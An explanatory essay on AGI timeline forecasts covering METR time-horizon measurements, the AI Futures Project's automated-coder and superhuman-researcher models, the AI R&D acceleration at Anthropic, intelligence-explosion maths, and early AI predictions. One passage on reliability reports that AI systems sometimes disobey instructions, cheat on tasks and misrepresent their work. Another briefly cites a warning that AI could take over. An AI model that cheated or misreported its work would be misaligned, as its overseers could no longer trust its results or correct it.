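For the harder question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which trained judges try to identify it as a machine through text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions across many fields and solve programming problems. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, has a less demanding Turing test, a test of common-sense reading, a school mathematics exam and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Manifold's betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria for the harder question.

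Neither set of conditions matches what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the harder set as both too strict and too lax. It includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote jobs and still fail. But it leaves out long projects and original scientific work, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

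In 2020, the median forecast on the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was about fifty years away. By February 2025 it was April 2030, but it has since moved later. In August 2025 the median was July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before the end of November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041. In March 2026 it was September 2032.

The forecast for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has also moved later. The median was May 2, 2027 in July 2025 and June 23, 2028 in June 2026, a delay of almost fourteen months in an eleven-month period. The delay is odd because AI models improved a great deal over that period.

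One possible reason is that someone must test and announce a system that meets all four conditions. A forecaster who thinks current models could pass still has to guess when someone will test whether one can learn Montezuma's Revenge under the stated rules. Forecasters may also have overreacted to the reasoning models of early 2025. Both readings predate November 2026, when several forecasters who rely on trends moved their dates much earlier.

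### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR. It has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. Then it has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

```
P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the model itself runs.

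The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the 50% horizon more than doubled to 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours), while the 80% horizon rose by less than half, to 70 minutes.

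The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the best models start to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the task suite behind these figures gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

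The growth rate of time horizons matters as much as their current length. METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, but its more recent estimate is about four months. Going from a 50% horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The second row of the table starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

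| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

Two forecasters who both accept METR's data can therefore disagree by more than two years about when AI will manage a month's work. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. AI companies have been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and once that share is sizable, they can't keep increasing it so fast.

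It is also unclear whether every doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the usual assumption held fairly well, so the problem affects the early trend more than the recent one.

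Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This made the trend line steeper. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

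Results from ordinary work are much lower. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents therefore have an even chance of success on tasks of around two or three hours, compared with METR's figure of 12 hours for a model released in February. Their success rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models.

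Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, based on horizons at 80% success. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. There is clearly a gap now, but it is harder to judge whether it is growing. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by the autumn they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. This suggests that the horizon at least doubled in well under a year. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

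### From trends to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses such trends to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates the arrival date in three ways.

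The forecasters' original method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for an automated coder. But nobody knows how long that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Another method uses the leading AI company's annualized revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this curve to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder.

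They prefer a third method, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift *minus one* doubles at a steady rate:

```
months to go = doubling time × log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )
```

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Keeping his other two numbers fixed gives these dates:

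| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its study underestimated how much AI helps, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

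All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. All the methods also rely on AI capabilities continuing to grow at roughly the recent rate.

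The group's forecasts had already moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both medians moved slightly earlier again in August. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to account for factors the model omits.

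### The jump of November 2026

On November 5, METR published a report on the pace of AI development inside Anthropic, where METR researchers had spent eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

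Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company that no longer wanted human researchers would hardly need human programmers, so this forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027.

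They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

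The earliest date is the hardest to trust. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match it leaves a small set of simulations in which automation happens unusually fast. But such an unlikely result may equally mean that the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

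Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also said progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the leading models since late 2024.

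The blogger Zvi thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the dates lie decades apart

Different definitions account for some of the gap. A superhuman AI researcher could replace one profession, whereas LEAP's AGI must outperform people in every desk occupation. But the AI Futures forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate *all* white-collar work will exist before 2028. LEAP's target is similar, yet its experts' medians imply only a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while LEAP's panelists could allow for regulation or war. The panelists also answered six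 months before METR's report on Anthropic. These differences would need to have large effects to explain a gap this wide.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same definition as Metaculus's harder one, and their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. The definition can't explain the difference, though ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may explain some of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree, although they work together and use the same model. In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that their biggest difference, apart from the model's parameters, is intuition. When they extend the progress of coding agents, Kokotajlo feels that it leads to an automated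 coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether the forecaster trusts a trend to continue. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the institute asked when it would reach eight hours. That would take 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at the recent rate and seventeen at the older one. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so the experts evidently expected the trend to slow sharply. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at just over three hours.

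## What leading researchers say about the date, and their reasons

The AI Futures Project publishes the models behind its forecasts, but most well-known AI researchers give their dates in interviews or essays, with a few sentences of explanation. The table lists some of these researchers, where they worked, the dates they recently gave, and what they expected to exist by then.

| Who | What they expect | When | Said in | Position |
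|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years (2028 or 2029) | October 2026 | Chief scientist of Alphabet, chairman of Google DeepMind, head of the drug company Isomorphic Labs |
| Dario Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Very likely within several years | January 2026 | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and 18 co-authors | AI that does most of the work of AI research, and possibly all of it | Within a few years | September 2026 | Universities (Hinton and Bengio), OpenAI (Pachocki), Anthropic (Clark) |
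| Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | November 2026 | AI Futures Project |

The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) takes Hassabis's date from a Wall Street Journal profile, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's date from an essay. The third row comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* These people are not all forecasting the same kind of AI. An AI that does AI research may lack many human abilities, so it could arrive well before the system Hassabis has in mind.

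The table is short because precise dates are rare. Most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and seldom update the ones they do make, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as Business Standard reports, but the phrase doesn't include a year. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which do the same in turn. Sceptics can be just as vague. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. That criticism is compatible with expecting AGI in 2032 or never.

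### The trend will continue

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues from recent progress that there is a "strong chance" powerful AI will come very soon. Three years before the essay, AI struggled with elementary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026 it was making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. He reports similar rates of improvement in biology, physics and finance, but adds that the exponential improvement may not continue.

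The argument depends on two premises: that progress will continue at roughly its recent pace, and that the abilities people measure are the ones that matter. In March 2025 Todd supported the first premise by naming four sources of progress: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and better software for giving them tools and long tasks. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and none had stopped by October 2026.

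Even so, the date depends on how fast AI improves. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, assuming that the length of task AI can do doubles about every three months. Starting from METR's figure of 16 hours in May 2026, two years of doubling every three months would bring AI to tasks that take a person about two years of full-time work. If the length doubled every four months, as METR recently estimated, AI would reach tasks that take about six months.

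The second premise is harder to defend. A trend in measured abilities doesn't show that AI will acquire an ability nobody measures, such as learning a new job over half a year. Amodei's best reply is that if AI is improving at coding, mathematics, biology and finance at once, it would be odd for every other ability to stay the same. However, many of the abilities that have improved fastest are ones where a computer can check the answer, so other abilities may improve more slowly.

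### AI is speeding up AI research

The earliest forecasts assume that AI is taking over AI research and will therefore make the existing trend steeper. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which says the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Todd extends that curve and finds that Anthropic's model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as one of several methods that give similar dates.

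Five months of data is little to extrapolate from, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so he used several standard economic models of how it combines with the rest. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he assumed that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and an agent that writes needlessly long programs would raise the count without helping anyone. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

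METR's November assessment of Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring how quickly the models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause this.

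The figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi writes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

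Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

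If the employees are right about a twelvefold gain, but AI can help with only half of the company's research, a job that used to take 100 days would take about 54. The half AI can't help with would still take 50 days, and the other half would take about four, so the company would work only 1.8 times as fast. If AI could help with 90% of the work, the company would work 5.7 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore consistent with a doubling for the company, whose speed depends largely on how much of the work AI still can't do.

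Insiders say this remaining share is important. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and he attributes this conclusion to METR. OpenAI also says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet, but it aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement.

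The strongest reason to take the speed-up seriously may be that it surprised the people who measured it. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for such risks. METR agreed, however, that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low.

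### Whether the acceleration would feed itself

Doubling the pace of research would halve the remaining time to AGI, which could still leave many years. To move a forecast from 2050 to 2028, a forecaster has to believe that the speed-up will keep growing. Better AI adds to the research workforce, which could sustain that growth, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, which could slow it.

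*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* compares these forces with an equation from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour:

```
dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ
```

The exponent λ describes how much progress rises with more labour, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, the co-authors assume that software twice as good provides twice as much labour, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth rate of software quality, where *c* is a constant:

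```
(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)
```

The co-authors use the ratio *r* = λ/β. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows down when *r* is below 1.

Their main evidence is Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical progress in three areas of AI research, which gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. The co-authors assume that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about that fast. The table shows how the results change with *r*. The last column uses the bottom of the 90% interval for one area and keeps β at 1.01.

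| Months needed for | r = 1.39 (average) | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Fourth doubling | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.7 |
| All five | 14 | 22.5 | 34 |

With the average values, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. With the lowest value, the acceleration would fade. The data don't rule that out, since two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

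The estimates of *r* may also be too high. Companies were rapidly adding computing power during the period the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. The co-authors acknowledge both problems. The equation must also fail at some point, because with *r* above 1 it leads to infinite progress in a finite time.

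All these calculations start from the point when AI does all AI research. The co-authors estimate that the automated workforce could then number 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. But even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one brilliant one, and many would duplicate each other's work or have to wait for someone else's results.

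### What today's systems cannot do

The first argument for later dates is that today's systems lack some necessary abilities. Even Hassabis, who gives one of the earliest dates, said in an April 2026 interview that researchers still had to solve continuous learning, memory and reasoning, and that systems needed to become more consistent (described in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He thinks AGI requires solving these problems, so his date depends on researchers doing so within two or three years.

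The ability to learn on the job may be the most important one that language models lack. An employee can remember mistakes and become much better at the job within a year. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes and whatever else fits in its input. Even with longer inputs, assistants can lose track of important information during long tasks. If most jobs depend on knowledge that people pick up only by doing them, a model could pass every professional exam and still do those jobs poorly.

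One reply is that companies can add new knowledge by training the next model. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so developers could use lessons from one model to train its successor within months. That could help with mistakes that many users encounter, but it would help much less with what an employee learns about one office, unless the developer trained a separate model for each customer.

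Another gap concerns the physical world. The systems behind early forecasts learn quickly in fields such as mathematics and coding, where they can immediately find out whether an attempt worked. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors point out that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a notice about Amodei's essay, observes that his definition of powerful AI omits robust generalization, abstraction and world models, which are a system's internal models of how its surroundings behave. His "country of geniuses" must be smarter than top people in most fields, work independently for long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies and operate much faster than people, but it does not need a body.

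Supporters of early dates can accept all this and still expect AGI soon. AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so AI could automate it first, and the automated researchers could then improve robots and world models. This argument is stronger for AGI that does desk work than for HLMI, which includes every manual task, because even millions of automated researchers would have to wait for people or machines to build and test the robots.

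AI systems are unreliable even at tasks done on a computer. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one error ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

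The same arithmetic supports an early date. Reducing errors from one in a hundred steps to one in a thousand turns an unreliable system into a fairly good one, so a modest improvement in each step could suddenly make AI useful for long projects. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes doesn't need such a low error rate. Correction is easiest when the system can test the result, as with a program, and harder when nobody will know for years whether a decision was right.

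### Data, computing power and money

Progress might also slow because companies run out of resources such as internet text. The supply of text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, according to research cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Companies already get around this in mathematics and coding by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. How far that will work in other fields is unclear.

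Computing power may be a harder limit, because improving software doesn't produce more chip factories. In April, Hassabis called it the largest bottleneck. Researchers need computing power both to train models and to test ideas, and the limited data suggest that AI can't keep accelerating through software alone if the tests must grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a larger automated workforce might improve these predictions. But some ideas work only at large scale, so the co-authors call the evidence mixed.

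Some work also takes time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more. If each new generation of AI needed a full three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, even if AI did all the other work instantly. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving one model several times or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

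The companies also have to pay for all this. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027. Another tenfold increase would take it to a quarter of the economy, so spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

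Much of the apparent acceleration in these figures comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue and keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic keeps growing tenfold. Their combined revenue then grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate would keep rising towards tenfold only if Anthropic could maintain its pace after becoming the larger company.

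METR looked inside Anthropic for limits of this kind, including limits on computing power, data and new ideas. It saw no evidence that any would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Even if the conclusion is right, we can infer little from it about the years after 2027, when a shortage of data or money would matter most to the later forecasts.

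### How the dates have moved since 2023

FutureSearch compares forecasters' dates for AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it admits that this definition only loosely fits some of their forecasts. From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

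Hassabis's dates show how quickly a forecast can change. His April and June statements come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and his December and May statements come from Tom's Guide.

| Said in | Time until AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
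| June 2026 | Three to five years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

In ten months, the early end of his range moved about two years earlier and the late end moved six years earlier. Most of the change therefore came from dropping the slow scenarios. The Free Press Journal warns that other outlets report longer estimates from early 2026, so his timeline may not have shortened as steadily as the table suggests.

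Kokotajlo moved his forecast later and then earlier. His group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating coding in 2027, though he says his own forecast was already somewhat later. By the end of that year his forecast was "around 2030". In April 2026 he made his median date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons, including that progress was faster than expected and that he had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone makes the date a little over six months earlier, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his judgement of one model. In November, after METR's assessment, he again forecast 2027, this time for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and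 colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speed-up was by then five months ahead of the 2025 scenario.

Others also revised their forecasts after METR's assessment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause in development. Zvi thinks many of these people were correcting for not having believed what the AI companies had been saying about themselves.

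FutureSearch finds these waves of revision suspicious. Forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own dates will move, because someone who expects next year's models to make her date earlier already has a reason to move it today. Forecasters can reasonably all move in the same direction when they see the same surprising evidence. But if their dates move later whenever releases disappoint and earlier whenever one impresses, their current dates may partly reflect how impressive the most recent model was.

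### What public statements cannot show

Company leaders, like the Anthropic employees surveyed in August, are a self-selected group with inside knowledge. 80,000 Hours adds that they have an incentive to exaggerate because they need to raise money. Todd's review suggests that what leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's estimate of two to three years by the same proportion would give a rough range of 2028 to 2035. However, Todd's rule comes from short-term predictions and may not apply to AGI.

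Not all the incentives favour predicting an early date. Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin notes that AI stocks fell and that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Those statements are hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price. Speakers may have other purposes too. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

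Definitions also change from one statement to the next. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. In later essays, he refers to "powerful AI", a "country of geniuses" and, in September 2026, "critical levels" of ability. Because these may be different milestones, it's hard to tell from the statements alone how far his forecast has moved.

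Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by asking whether AI could repeat Einstein's discoveries, but two news outlets describe the test differently. In The Free Press Journal's version, the system knows only what people knew by 1911 and has to work out general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), it has only the knowledge of 1901 and has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both tests are far harder than most people's jobs, so a system could do nearly all office work and still fail them.

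Company insiders may also be relying on evidence they can't share, such as the data Anthropic removed from METR's report. But outsiders who saw it might still disagree about the date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations who had seen it remained very uncertain.

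## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check today's AGI forecasts yet, but the dates predicted in many older AI forecasts have passed. A few of these were for human-level AI itself, and many more were for steps towards it, such as a computer chess champion or a given score on a mathematics test. The founders of the field mostly predicted dates that were too early, while forecasters in the past few years have more often predicted dates that were too late.

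### The founders' predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, including one that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published version of a lecture Simon had given the previous November, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements". The chess forecast took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon had little to extrapolate from. He told his audience that there were still very few successful programs, and the chess programs he mentioned played only at a rudimentary level.

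Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1985, which fits the usual date of 1965 for the remark. But Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and quotes the surrounding sentences, in which Simon expected people to keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage. His example was operating earth-moving equipment, which people would still do because the machines would be worth more elsewhere. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. Still, the claim about what machines would be capable of is hard to read as much weaker than a forecast of full automation of labour, and it had not come true by 1980 or 1985.

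Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled thinking at the time that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest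 record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981.

The mathematician I. J. Good publicly revised his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If the two targets are roughly the same, his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24.

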